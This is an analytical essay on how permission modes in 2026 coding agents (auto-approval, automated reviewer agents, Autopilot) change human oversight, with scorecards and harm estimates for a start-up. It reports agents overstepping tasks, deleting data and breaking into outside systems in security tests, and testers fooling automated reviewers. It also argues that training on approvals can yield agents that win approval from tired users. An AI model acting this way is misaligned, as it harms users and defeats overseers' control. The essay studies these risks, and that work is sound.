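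Changes that people later reverse give a rough idea of what review missed. Kraishan found that projects reversed 11.5% of merged human-written changes within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 6.1% of Codex's. Codex had the lowest rate even though only 5.4% of its pull requests had any record of review. The most likely reason is that Codex was getting easier work. Reversal counts are useful for comparing two products on similar tasks, but across different tasks they can make the less careful product look better.

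### What changes with experience

Users approve fewer actions by hand as they get used to a product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise is people getting round to changing a setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual, and some may have been willing to skip approval from the start.

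Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would mean they still oversee the work, but in a different way. It concludes that nobody should require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

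The figures can also be read more pessimistically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. A 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether users stepped in at the right moments.

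Human review also seems to be less common on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to watching may be slower or look different in law, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but a lawyer can't test an indemnity clause that way.

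A founder will get a fairer comparison by measuring review among customers who have had each product for a while, such as those in their sixth month. In its first month, a confirming tool will have mostly new users, who review more carefully, and a rival that has been on sale for two years will not. Comparing the two companies' current averages would therefore favour the new tool, but that advantage will fade as its users get used to it.

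### Whether supervising agents wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that today's agents damage the oversight they depend on, which it sums up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person supervising an agent is usually also using it to get a job done. She has to judge each request as an expert, remember the agent's whole plan, and keep up with more text than she can read. After enough routine requests, approval fatigue sets in. Over months she also does less of the underlying work herself, so her skill fades and she is least ready to step in on the rare occasion when it matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

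They also worry about training agents on user approvals, which developers often treat as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will produce agents that are better at getting tired users to approve their work. The users then review even less carefully, and the next round of training data is worse.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for its claims varies. Research on fatigue and on people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion goes back decades and covers many fields. The evidence that AI agents erode skill is newer and includes a lot of self-report. The tester study supports the claim about fatigue within a session, but it was too short to show anything about skill over months.

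Most of the remedies they list would carry over to a contract tool.

| Remedy | What it might look like with contracts |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction, which makes the user think before she accepts | The lawyer notes her own view of the liability clause before she sees the tool's rewrite |
| Decision design, which saves her attention for choices that need it | The tool fixes numbering by itself and presents all the payment terms as one decision |
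| Behavioural monitoring, which tests whether review is working | The firm occasionally plants a known bad clause and checks whether anyone spots it |
| Training | Each lawyer reviews one contract a month without the tool |
| Workload and scheduling | Two lawyers split a long contract, or the tool suggests a break after forty decisions |
| Role design | The lawyer who signs off earns nothing extra for finishing more contracts |

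The entrant controls only some of these remedies. A software company can build the first two and supply the planted clauses, but the law firm decides who gets a break and how it pays its lawyers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remedies have drawbacks. Users may dislike a product that makes them think harder. Monitoring how carefully people review is also a form of workplace surveillance, and once an employer rewards a measure, staff will learn to score well on it. A lawyer who knows that the firm plants bad clauses may look for those instead of real ones.

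They reply to several objections. The one most relevant to comparing products is that people will get used to agents as they got used to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine gives you results to judge, whereas an agent acts and you have to authorise its actions as they happen. This seems right about the difficulty but doesn't settle whether people will adapt. The rise in interruptions among Claude Code's experienced users could be early adaptation, or it could equally be more people noticing late that something has gone wrong.

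Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that asking people to approve every action works badly, but the two disagree about what should replace it. Anthropic uses an automated check for routine decisions and wants people to be able to step in when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but doubt that people will still be able to step in unless the product and the employer keep them in practice. A study could help settle this by planting serious errors in the work of people who have used agents for a year and people who haven't, then comparing how many each group catches.

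Review also depends on what the product gives the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons that fitted the project and evidence beyond the automatic tests, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and look after the code later. These are stated preferences, and people under pressure may behave differently. Still, the answers suggest that an entrant could improve review without adding prompts, for instance by having the tool attach the client's instruction to each edit it proposes.

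### A scorecard for two products

The scorecard below collects these measures, with one column for the entrant's product and one for the comparison product. If the comparison is a mixture, as it was for the ninety law firms, each candidate needs its own column.

| What to record | How to find out | Entrant's product | Comparison product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens before the product acts, on default settings | Install it and try it | | |
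| Share of customers still on that setting after six months | Usage data, customer interviews | | |
| Share of plans that a person reads before work starts | Usage data, watching users | | |
| Share of hard-to-reverse actions (sending, deleting, paying) that wait for a person | Test account, customers' settings | | |
| Share of finished work that only the user checks | Document history, interviews | | |
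| Share of finished work that a second person checks | Document history, interviews | | |
| What the reviewer sees: size of each change, reasons, evidence | Sample outputs | | |
| Share of planted errors that people catch early in a session | Controlled test | | |
| Share that they catch after fifty decisions | Controlled test | | |
| Share of planted errors that an automated check stops, and of harmless actions that it blocks | Controlled test | | |
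| Share of finished work that someone later has to correct | Customers' records, on similar tasks | | |
| Who uses it, and for what kind of work | Customer lists, interviews | | |

The last row is a check on the others, because if the entrant's customers are tax specialists and the rival's are general practices, a gap in any other row may come from the customers. Each entry should also include the date and the name of whoever measured it, because a rival's figure from before a default setting changed is of little use, and a company's figure about itself needs extra scrutiny.

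The comparison for the ninety firms (55% of contracts sent without approval versus none) fills only the row on hard-to-reverse actions. An entrant that can fill the rows on settings and amounts but not those on planted errors can claim that people look at its output more often, though not yet that they catch more errors.

Most founders will skip the planted-error test, though it isn't expensive. The entrant could recruit twenty lawyers and give each of them six old contracts in her own field, three to review with each tool, in random order. Each contract would contain one clause that a competent lawyer should reject, placed at random among the edits so that the effect of tiredness can be separated from differences in how fast the lawyers work. Some of the bad clauses should be plainly dangerous and others should merely contradict the client's instructions, since an automated check may stop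 the dangerous ones and miss the others. The entrant would have to pay for a licence to the rival's product and about a day of each lawyer's time. With sixty contracts on each side, the test would detect a large difference in what people catch but miss a small one.

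## Testing whether one product's design changes rivals and users

The entrant's scorecard covers its own customers and those of the comparison product. A founder may also want to claim that the design influenced rival products, but this is hard to check because rivals keep changing their products for their own reasons. Within seven weeks in spring 2026, the makers of three coding agents changed how their products ask for permission. Their dated records show how easily an outsider could mistake changes made around the same time for influence.

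### How a design could spread

Rivals copy features that win customers. If the maker of the sending tool keeps losing deals to the confirming tool, it can add an approval screen in one update. The entrant then loses its advantage, but the screen may reach far more people than the entrant would. If the sending tool has 2,000 customers and a quarter of them switch the screen on, it reaches 500 firms, more than five times the ninety in the earlier example. If the rival would have added the screen a year later anyway, the entrant gets credit for one year of extra review at those firms.

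Users also carry habits from one product to another. A lawyer who has spent two years accepting changes clause by clause may look for the same control when she joins a firm that uses the sending tool. Approval fatigue can also carry over, leading her to approve changes without reading them closely. To test for these effects, an entrant could compare how its former users and lawyers who never used the confirming tool set up a rival's product. Any difference might not be due to the tool, since people who chose a firm with a careful tool may have been careful to begin with.

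Buyers can write a feature into their purchasing terms. If a bank requires a lawyer's approval on every outgoing contract, every vendor that wants its business must comply, including vendors that have never heard of the entrant. Makers of coding agents already provide controls for such buyers. OpenAI (2026), describing how its staff use its coding agent Codex, separates settings that employees can change from requirements that administrators impose. OpenAI's requirements keep Codex inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer outside which the agent can't act freely, so employees can't choose the mode that removes it.

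Some buyers want fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight, and people review the finished pull requests in the morning. A founder who hopes buyers will spread her design should find out when they want a person to step in.

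### Foundations that later products inherit

Later products can also inherit a design from whatever their makers build on. Forethought uses the term "differential paradigm development" for helping safer-seeming approaches to AI succeed. Its example is favouring agents that programmers assemble from a language model and ordinary software over agents trained as a whole, because people can see more of what an assembled agent is doing. The term also covers how important applications fit together and the institutions around AI development.

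The case for promoting a design approach early relies on path dependence. What people build later depends on the foundations available to them, so an early push could have a lasting effect. A company can build something impressive with its preferred approach, which attracts other builders, or publish a benchmark that rewards the approach's strengths. It can also encourage customers to ask for a feature that the approach provides easily, so that rivals would face the same requirement in purchasing terms.

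Forethought has several doubts about promoting a particular approach. Some approaches may win whatever anyone does, although it doesn't think the outcome is completely inevitable. Companies with a lot of money often develop the dominant approaches, and competing with them could be very expensive. Forethought suggests that the realistic goal may be to fund a promising early approach well enough for a serious attempt, and that it's a worse bet to keep funding one that would already have taken off if it were going to. Promoting an approach may also speed up AI in general more than building one application would. That would bring back the worry about speeding up AI, which was supposed to go away if a rival would earn the same revenue anyway.

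Other companies are unlikely to build on a contract start-up's confirmation screen. Forethought admits that the line between applications and foundations is blurry, since an application in one generation of technology can become the basis of the next. Other companies might, however, build on a free file format that records each proposed edit, the reason for it and the lawyer who accepted it. An entrant that claims this kind of influence should be able to name what others will build on and at least one company that has started building on it.

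The coding products provide a small, literal example. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. *Agent IDE* (2026), a programming environment based on that code, contains OpenAI's early work on an automated reviewer. The reviewer came with the rest of the code and may be switched off, so its presence is weak evidence of anyone's practice.

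### How competition can make a careful product less careful

Each of these routes can also spread autonomy. A rival can copy the sending tool's speed, and a lawyer used to that speed may resent the confirming tool at her next firm.

Careful products inconvenience their users every day. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts*, David Ramel tested an agent in Microsoft's code editor by asking it to read a blog post, draft a 700-word article, find a code repository and check the word count. With approval prompts on, the agent stopped nine times in one early test and thirteen times in another.

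Each stop also wastes more working time as models improve. An agent that can work for only five minutes loses little by waiting for an answer, while one that could work all night loses most of the night if it asks a question at midnight. Anthropic says its automated check makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission.

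A careful company might therefore drop its prompts to keep up with a faster rival, or because its customers have switched them off. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason mattered, since a company worried about sales can truthfully say that its users had stopped reading the prompts.

### The permission modes of 2026

At the start of March 2026, VS Code (Microsoft's editor), Claude Code and Codex all had a mode in which the agent stopped to ask the user's permission. Over the next eight months, their makers added ways for the agent to continue without asking.

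| Date | Product | Change | What checks an action in the new mode | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | VS Code | Autopilot, a preview feature | Nothing; the agent approves its own tool use | No |
| 24 March | Claude Code | Auto mode, a research preview | A second model, before each action | No |
| 23 April | Codex | Auto-review | A second agent, when an action would leave the sandbox | No |
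| 14 August | Claude Code | Auto mode for new sessions on several plans | A second model, before each action | Yes |
| 22 October (announced) | Most other Claude apps | An automated check for new sessions on several plans | An automated check | Yes, from the following week |

Autopilot goes furthest because it also answers the agent's questions. VS Code already had a setting called Bypass Approvals, which removes the permission prompts but still lets the agent stop to ask a question. Ramel tested the difference by telling the agent to ask him which repository to link if it found several. Under Bypass Approvals, it asked and waited. Under Autopilot, it asked, got no immediate reply because he was briefly distracted, and chose for itself. Autopilot is far from being a default, since users have to enable it and click through a warning.

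Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a middle path between approving every file change and command and skipping permissions altogether. At launch the company still recommended running it in isolated environments. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, notes that it came with a long list of default rules, such as one that blocks an agent from pushing code straight to a project's main branch. He was unconvinced, because the AI check can give different answers to the same question. He would rather have a sandbox that blocks files and network connections by fixed rules.

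Codex has such a sandbox, and its Auto-review feature decides requests to act outside it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. The main agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for permission when it needs to go outside. A second agent then reads a shortened record of the session and the proposed action, and approves or refuses with a reason. After a refusal, the main agent must find a safer method or ask the user. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty, Codex stops the turn. The user can ask for one refused action to go ahead, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse.

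Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 need approval. Auto-review approves 713 of those and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops for the user's approval. The user therefore gets three requests instead of 720, which is 240 times fewer.

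Whether that means less oversight depends on what the user did before. Someone who used to answer all 720 requests now answers three, while someone who used Full Access, the Codex mode without a sandbox, answered none and now has a second agent checking the 720 riskier actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review accounts for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff use in the Codex desktop app, but they don't say which mode those people used before. They also warn that testers sometimes fooled the reviewer, and that it doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox.

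### What has changed since the launches

Anthropic has expanded auto mode quickly. In March it was a preview for one type of plan and was off by default in the Claude desktop app. By August it was the default in Claude Code for individual and Team plans, and Anthropic had stopped charging those users for the extra computing. The October announcement extends the same kind of check to most Claude apps. Anthropic has given large companies more time to object. In August it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change, and in October it was still promising to email them before auto mode became their default.

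Over the summer the public learned that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Neither company visibly brought back human approval for its customers. Anthropic went ahead with the new default two weeks after disclosing its own incidents, though it did tighten the check. Auto mode now won't send code or secrets to outside destinations even if the user asks, and it checks whether a destination is public before allowing an upload. Anthropic credits some of this work to a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in coding sessions, and doesn't mention the incidents.

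Codex's default seems not to have changed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox with no network access and a rule for when the agent must stop and ask, which matches the default that Trębacz and colleagues described in April. The incidents are also weaker evidence about customer settings than they look, because the agents were running in the companies' own tests, where no customer was present to approve anything.

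The October change could affect the contract example, which assumed that 10% of contracts would leave the model developer's assistant without a lawyer's approval. If the developer replaced approval prompts with an automated check that allowed outgoing emails, that share could rise, which would increase the entrant's measured advantage. The entrant would not have caused this, so it shouldn't describe the change as a benefit of its influence.

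### Who copied whom

The launch dates suggest imitation. Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March, and OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review thirty days later.

OpenAI's code points to a different explanation. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a change to Codex dated 7 March, 17 days before Anthropic's launch, already sent approval requests to a second agent, the "guardian", instead of the user. Codex refused a request if the guardian crashed or took too long, and approved it only if the guardian gave a risk score below 80. On 9 March, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) changed the feature's label to "Automatic approval review". On 13 March, Cunningham's *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI* extended it to more kinds of action and listed the original setting, `guardian_approval`, as deprecated.

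Those dates come from public copies of Codex's repository. OpenAI's own pages show that the guardian became Auto-review. The *Changelog* lists a change called "Guardian -> Auto-Review" in version 0.122.0, and the documentation places the reviewer's default policy in a folder called `guardian`. So OpenAI had built a working version and started calling it automatic before Anthropic released anything.

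Anthropic seems unlikely to have copied OpenAI from Codex's public code, because seventeen days is a short time to read that code, build an equivalent and write the long list of rules that Willison found at launch. Engineers at either company may still have heard about the other's plans, which no code history would show.

The two companies probably responded separately to the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff letting Codex run any command that started with "python", and Anthropic found Claude Code users writing the same kind of rule. Both companies explain their new modes by pointing to users who approve without thinking or turn the prompts off. Neither gives a competitor's product as a reason, although companies rarely do. The designs also differ, which fits separate invention. Anthropic checks every action, while OpenAI checks only those that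 would leave the sandbox. Both designs stop relying on the check after three refusals in a row, but two teams could easily choose that number independently.

Anthropic's launch may still have affected OpenAI's timing. In March the guardian was an option in Codex's experimental menu, off by default, and a competitor's launch is a good reason to finish and announce a feature. An internal OpenAI plan from early March with a release date would help settle this. Without one, the most anyone could reasonably credit to Anthropic is that Codex users got Auto-review some weeks sooner.

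Microsoft's Autopilot arrived two days after the first guardian change and works differently, so copying between those two is even less plausible. The three companies converged on fewer interruptions, but one left out the automated check, and only Anthropic made its new mode the default. A start-up whose rival adds a similar feature can expect the same doubts about whether it influenced the rival. Some of the change also happened inside one company. When Anthropic extends a Claude Code setting to its other apps, that counts as drift rather than spillover.

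### Signal and WhatsApp

The history of the Signal protocol provides much stronger evidence of influence. The protocol encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipient can read them. Open Whisper Systems, a small group that relied on grants and donations, developed it for its messaging app TextSecure, the forerunner of Signal. In November 2014 the group announced that WhatsApp was building the protocol into its Android app. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished adding it to all its platforms, which gave about a billion people encrypted messages by default.

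WhatsApp used Open Whisper Systems' protocol, and both organisations said so publicly. Open Whisper Systems' developers also helped build it into WhatsApp, so the evidence of influence doesn't depend on dates alone.

Several things made this possible. Open Whisper Systems had published its code, so WhatsApp's engineers could examine it before relying on it. The group wanted the protocol to spread and had no sales to lose by helping a much larger service. WhatsApp's founders wanted encryption, and at the time the company didn't make money from the content of messages. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance had made privacy a bigger concern for everyone involved. Users had to do little more than install an update.

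Facebook Messenger shows how much the last condition matters. It added the same protocol in 2016, but only as an option for individual conversations, partly because full encryption made it harder to offer features such as the same chat history on every device. Meta didn't start making it the default until December 2023.

Even in the WhatsApp case, Apple had used end-to-end encryption in iMessage since 2011, so WhatsApp might well have encrypted its messages eventually with a design of its own. Open Whisper Systems can fairly claim that its work led WhatsApp to do so sooner, and probably better.

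A confirmation screen lacks most of these advantages. It takes a lawyer's time on every contract, and a rival that copies it makes its own product slower. The parts of a careful contract tool that take none of the user's time are more likely to spread to rivals. The entrant could publish code that keeps a full record of every edit, or that delays outgoing emails for ten minutes so that a lawyer can cancel them. It could also release a free set of contracts with planted bad clauses for any vendor to test its tool on. Open Whisper Systems could give away its best work because its goal was to spread that work. A start-up with investors may find it much harder to help a rival, so a founder who expects spillover should say which parts of the product she is willing to give away.

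### Evidence that would show spillover

The table sets out what would support a contract start-up's claim and how the two real cases compare.

| Evidence | What would support the start-up's claim | Coding agents in 2026 | Signal and WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The rival starts work on an approval screen after the entrant's launch | OpenAI had working code before Anthropic's launch | The protocol existed before WhatsApp adopted it |
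| Stated reasons | The rival's notes from the time mention the entrant or the deals it lost to it | Both companies point to their own users | Both organisations described the collaboration |
| Shared parts | The rival uses the entrant's code, file format or wording | Agent IDE contains OpenAI's reviewer; Claude Code and Codex have separate designs | WhatsApp uses the protocol itself |
| Buyer requirements | Purchasing terms ask for something that only the entrant offered when the buyer wrote them | Administrators can restrict modes, but neither company names a buyer that asked for the other's design | Played little part |
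| Products the entrant never competed with | Accounting tools that sell to the same clients add similar approvals later | Anthropic's other apps changed, but they belong to the same company | Skype, mainly a calling service, added it as an option in 2018 |

Timing should run from when a rival began work, since the launch can be months later. Makers of most contract tools keep their code private, so the entrant will have to rely on job advertisements, test versions and conversations with former employees. Purchasing terms are easier to obtain. A start-up can ask ten customers for the questionnaires they sent to vendors before and after they bought the confirming tool, and check whether questions about lawyer approval appeared only afterwards.

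Products outside the entrant's market help show what would have happened without it. Suppose the share of rival contract tools with an approval screen rises from 10% to 40% in the two years after the launch, while the share among accounting tools that have no customers in common with the entrant rises from 10% to 30%. Something other than the entrant, such as a new professional rule or a well-publicised mistake, probably explains about 20 points of the rise in both markets. The entrant might explain the other ten among contract tools. If there are only ten rival contract tools, those ten points are one company, and the founder needs to find out why it changed.

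Accounting tools that do share customers with the entrant should be analyzed separately, because a change there could be spillover through buyers. If they add approvals a year after the contract tools do, and their clients are banks that had already demanded approval for contracts, influence is a good explanation. If every kind of office software adds approvals in the same month, a common cause is more likely.

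Before launch, the founder should write down which rivals she expects to change, what they will add and by when, and when they would have added it without her product. A funder can then check this prediction against the rivals' release notes. Otherwise, the founder can pick any rival that happened to add an approval screen and claim to have influenced it.

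## Putting the design difference into numbers

The scorecard gives an entrant percentages. To find out how much harm its design prevents, the entrant has to multiply those percentages by how much the products do and how often they go wrong. For one year of the entrant's own users, the formula is:

harmful actions avoided = N × p × (rE × cE − rR × cR)

N is the number of actions the users' agents take in a year, and p is the share that would do harm if nobody stopped them. A person reviews a share r of the actions and stops a share c of the harmful ones she reviews. E marks the entrant's product and R the rival's. If the comparison is with a mixture of rivals, the entrant should calculate r × c for each and take the weighted average.

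The entrant in this example sells a coding agent because most of the published evidence is about coding agents. The same formula would apply to a contract tool, with edits, saved files and outgoing emails as the actions. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, actions a year | 20 million | Invented |
| p, harmful share | 1 in 1,000 | Invented, then tested against published data |
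| rE, entrant's reviewed share | 60% | Invented |
| rR, rival's reviewed share | 10% | Invented |
| cE and cR, catch rates | 13.6% each | What Anthropic's paid testers stopped |

A small company could produce 20 million agent actions in a year. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions containing two million tool calls, the individual commands, edits and searches that an agent carries out. At about 111 tool calls a session, 900 people each running 200 sessions a year would produce 20 million.

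The agents attempt 20,000 harmful actions. The entrant's users review 12,000 of them and stop 1,632. With the rival's product, the same people would have reviewed 2,000 and stopped 272. The entrant's design prevents 1,360 more harmful actions than the rival's would have, or 6.8% of all attempts. The 18,368 actions that the entrant's users don't stop still happen.

### Adding an automated check

Now suppose both products also have an automated check that stops 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in the same study. That leaves 2,200 for people to catch. The extra review would catch 6.8% of those, or about 150, roughly a ninth as many as it would without the check.

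The estimate of 150 rests on the assumption that people and the check miss things independently, so that a person is as likely to stop a command that got past the check as any other. Anthropic's counts suggest that people are less likely to stop those commands. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them, or 5.2%. Using 5.2% instead of 13.6% lowers the gain from 150 to about 57. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly lie between 2% and 11%, which would put the gain between about 26 and 120.

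If only the rival has the check, the comparison reverses. About 2,170 harmful actions get through with the rival's product and 18,368 with the entrant's, so the entrant's users suffer about 16,200 more. Even if the entrant's reviewers stopped every harmful action they saw, the 8,000 in the unreviewed 40% would still go ahead, nearly four times the rival's total.

But suppose an automated check can't recognise half the harmful actions, such as the unwanted payment terms in the contract example. If only the rival has the check, the entrant's users then suffer about 7,400 more harmful actions. If both have it, the entrant avoids about 755.

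### Is one action in a thousand realistic?

The best public test of p comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when the developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 90.5% of these, the developer lost only effort and trust. In 1,372, the agent had damaged something, for instance by breaking the build or publishing the wrong page to a live site. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 of these cases, such as when the agent deleted work that nobody had saved elsewhere.

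Tang and colleagues count sessions rather than actions, so calculating a rate per action requires an estimate of session length. At 111 tool calls per session, the figure from Baumann and colleagues, about one action in 1,700 did damage. An earlier release of the same dataset averaged about 59 tool calls per session, which gives one in 900. The illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 is between these two estimates.

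It fits only if "harmful" includes damage that a user can easily repair. The rate for damage that was hard to reverse is about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 210,000. At those rates, the entrant in the example avoids seven to twelve harmful actions a year instead of 1,360.

These estimates are probably too low. They leave out damage that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without complaining, and they include only what got past whatever review took place, whereas p is the rate before review. The sorting by severity was also unreliable. The AI model agreed with the experts' final labels 64% of the time, and two experts working separately agreed with each other 71% of the time.

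Anthropic's study of agent autonomy provides a rough check. Only 0.8% of nearly a million actions on its public interface for developers appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agents in the example would take 160,000 irreversible actions a year. If all 20,000 harmful actions were irreversible, they would make up an eighth of that total, which is hard to believe of a product that people keep paying for.

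A founder should therefore decide what counts as harm before choosing p, and use separate values for repairable and permanent damage. If she quotes the 1,360, she should add that most are probably broken builds.

### Inputs that the design itself changes

The formula gives both products the same p, although design can change how often an agent tries something harmful. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 ordinary tasks, each with an opportunity to overstep, such as tidying a folder that held the only copy of some passwords. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks, although its results leave out runs that timed out.

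These rates are no guide to p itself, because every task contained a trap and the products ran with their permission checks off. The gap between products matters more here, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks. With a separate p for each product, the formula becomes:

harmful actions avoided = N × [pR × (1 − rR × cR) − pE × (1 − rE × cE)]

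If the entrant's agent attempts harmful actions half as often as the rival's, the entrant avoids about 10,500 harmful actions a year, nearly eight times the gain from extra review. If its agent attempts them 7.4% more often, the gain from extra review disappears. Founders may therefore prevent more harm by making the agent less likely to overstep than by improving its approval screens. One easy way is to have users state what is off limits. In a set of 76 paired tasks, Qu and colleagues found that removing such a statement from the request raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points, though the effect was much smaller across more varied tasks.

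The formula also assumes that people review harmful actions as often as harmless ones, but a good product would send them the risky ones. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version, an AI model approved eight actions and passed the other ten (56%) to the person, including all seven harmful ones. A rival that shows users one in ten actions, chosen well, could therefore show them more of the harmful ones than an entrant that shows six in ten at random. For this reason, r should be the share of planted bad actions that reach a person.

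Catch rates depend on design too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. The best design told volunteers what the requested step and the agent's earlier steps would do together. Those who saw it stopped 76%, though they also refused a few more legitimate requests. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the bad actions when every action needed their approval.

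Both experiments probably overstate what people catch at work, because a reviewer who sees a bad request every two or three prompts has reason to stay alert. In the example, she would see one in a thousand. If users of both products did catch 45% of bad requests, the entrant's gain would rise from 1,360 to 4,500. But if the rival asked rarely and well, so that its users caught 76%, while the entrant's tired users caught 13.6%, the entrant's gain would be only 112.

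The entrant's users check 10 million more actions a year than the rival's users would, or about 7,350 for every harmful action avoided. The volunteers took a median of 16 seconds over an ordinary prompt. At that speed, avoiding one harmful action takes about 33 hours of reviewing, and even at two seconds a prompt it takes four hours. That time is poorly spent if the harm is a broken build, but possibly very well spent if it is a deleted customer database. Reviewing only the irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts from 12 million a year to 160,000.

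### Spillover and time

Spillover can match the direct effect with a much smaller change in behaviour. Suppose the whole market is 50 times the entrant's size, has no automated checks, and has agents that attempt a million harmful actions a year. If the entrant's example raises the share of these actions that people review by one percentage point, they stop another 1,360. This equals the direct gain, because one point across the whole market covers as many actions as 50 points across the entrant's own.

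A founder could easily double her estimate this way, since nobody can reliably observe a one-point change. If the entrant instead lowers the market's reviewed share by one point, the direct gain disappears. If the whole market has automated checks, the one-point rise is worth only about 150, and less if people and checks miss the same things.

Time reduces the direct effect more predictably. If the rival matches the entrant's design after six months, the first-year gain halves to 680. Under the earlier estimate, in which a rival arrives after 10.8 months on average, the entrant avoids about 1,220 harmful actions over three years, compared with 4,080 if nobody ever matched it. This assumes that the rival's users get the new design on the day it is released. Drift has a similar effect. If the entrant's reviewed share slips from 60% to 35%, its yearly gain halves even if no rival changes anything.

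### Users who would have used no AI

The calculation so far assumes that every user would otherwise have bought the rival's product. If 20% of the entrant's users would instead have done the work by hand, the other 80% account for 1,088 fewer harmful actions than they would have with the rival's product. The agents used by the 20% attempt 4,000 harmful actions, and about 3,670 get through. Before subtracting the mistakes these people would have made by hand, the entrant has added about 2,590 harmful actions overall.

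People working by hand also make mistakes, and the result depends on how many. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner over the code in their dataset and counted the weaknesses each change introduced. They found 0.12 per thousand lines where people had written all the committed code, 0.15 where people and agents had both written some, and 0.47 where agents had written nearly all of it. Per line, hand-written code had about 26% as many weaknesses as agent-written code and 80% as many as jointly written code.

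| Harm done by hand, as a share of the 3,670 | Harm these users would have done anyway | New harm | Entrant's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,670 | 2,590 more harmful actions |
| 26% | 940 | 2,740 | 1,650 more |
| 70% | 2,590 | 1,090 | About zero |
| 80% | 2,940 | 740 | 350 fewer |

The entrant does better in the last row, so a founder has a better case if her users write code with the agent than if they hand all the work to it. But security weaknesses in code are only a stand-in for harmful actions, and people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. The figures are also per line, and someone with an agent may produce many more lines than she would have written herself.

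If people working by hand did no harm, the entrant would break even on harm when just under 7% of its users would otherwise have used no AI. In the earlier example, ten of the hundred law firms would have kept reviewing contracts by hand, which is above that threshold. The design argument is therefore strongest when a rival would otherwise have earned all of the entrant's revenue.

### Which inputs decide the sign

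The table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as they were, with no automated checks and no new users unless the row includes them.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the gain reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 20 million | None |
| Harmful share, if equal for both products | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Entrant's catch rate | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Share of harmful actions the rival's users review | 10% | 60% |
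| Catch rate of an automated check that only the rival has | No check | 7% |
| Entrant's harmful share compared with the rival's | Equal | 7% higher |
| Users who would have used no AI and done no harm by hand | None | 7% |

The 7% appears three times because extra review removes only about 7% of the harm that gets through with the rival's product, so anything that adds 7% back cancels the gain. N and p, if p is the same for both products, can make the gain larger or smaller but can't turn it into a loss. A founder therefore learns more by finding out whether the rival has an automated check than by spending a month refining her estimate of p.

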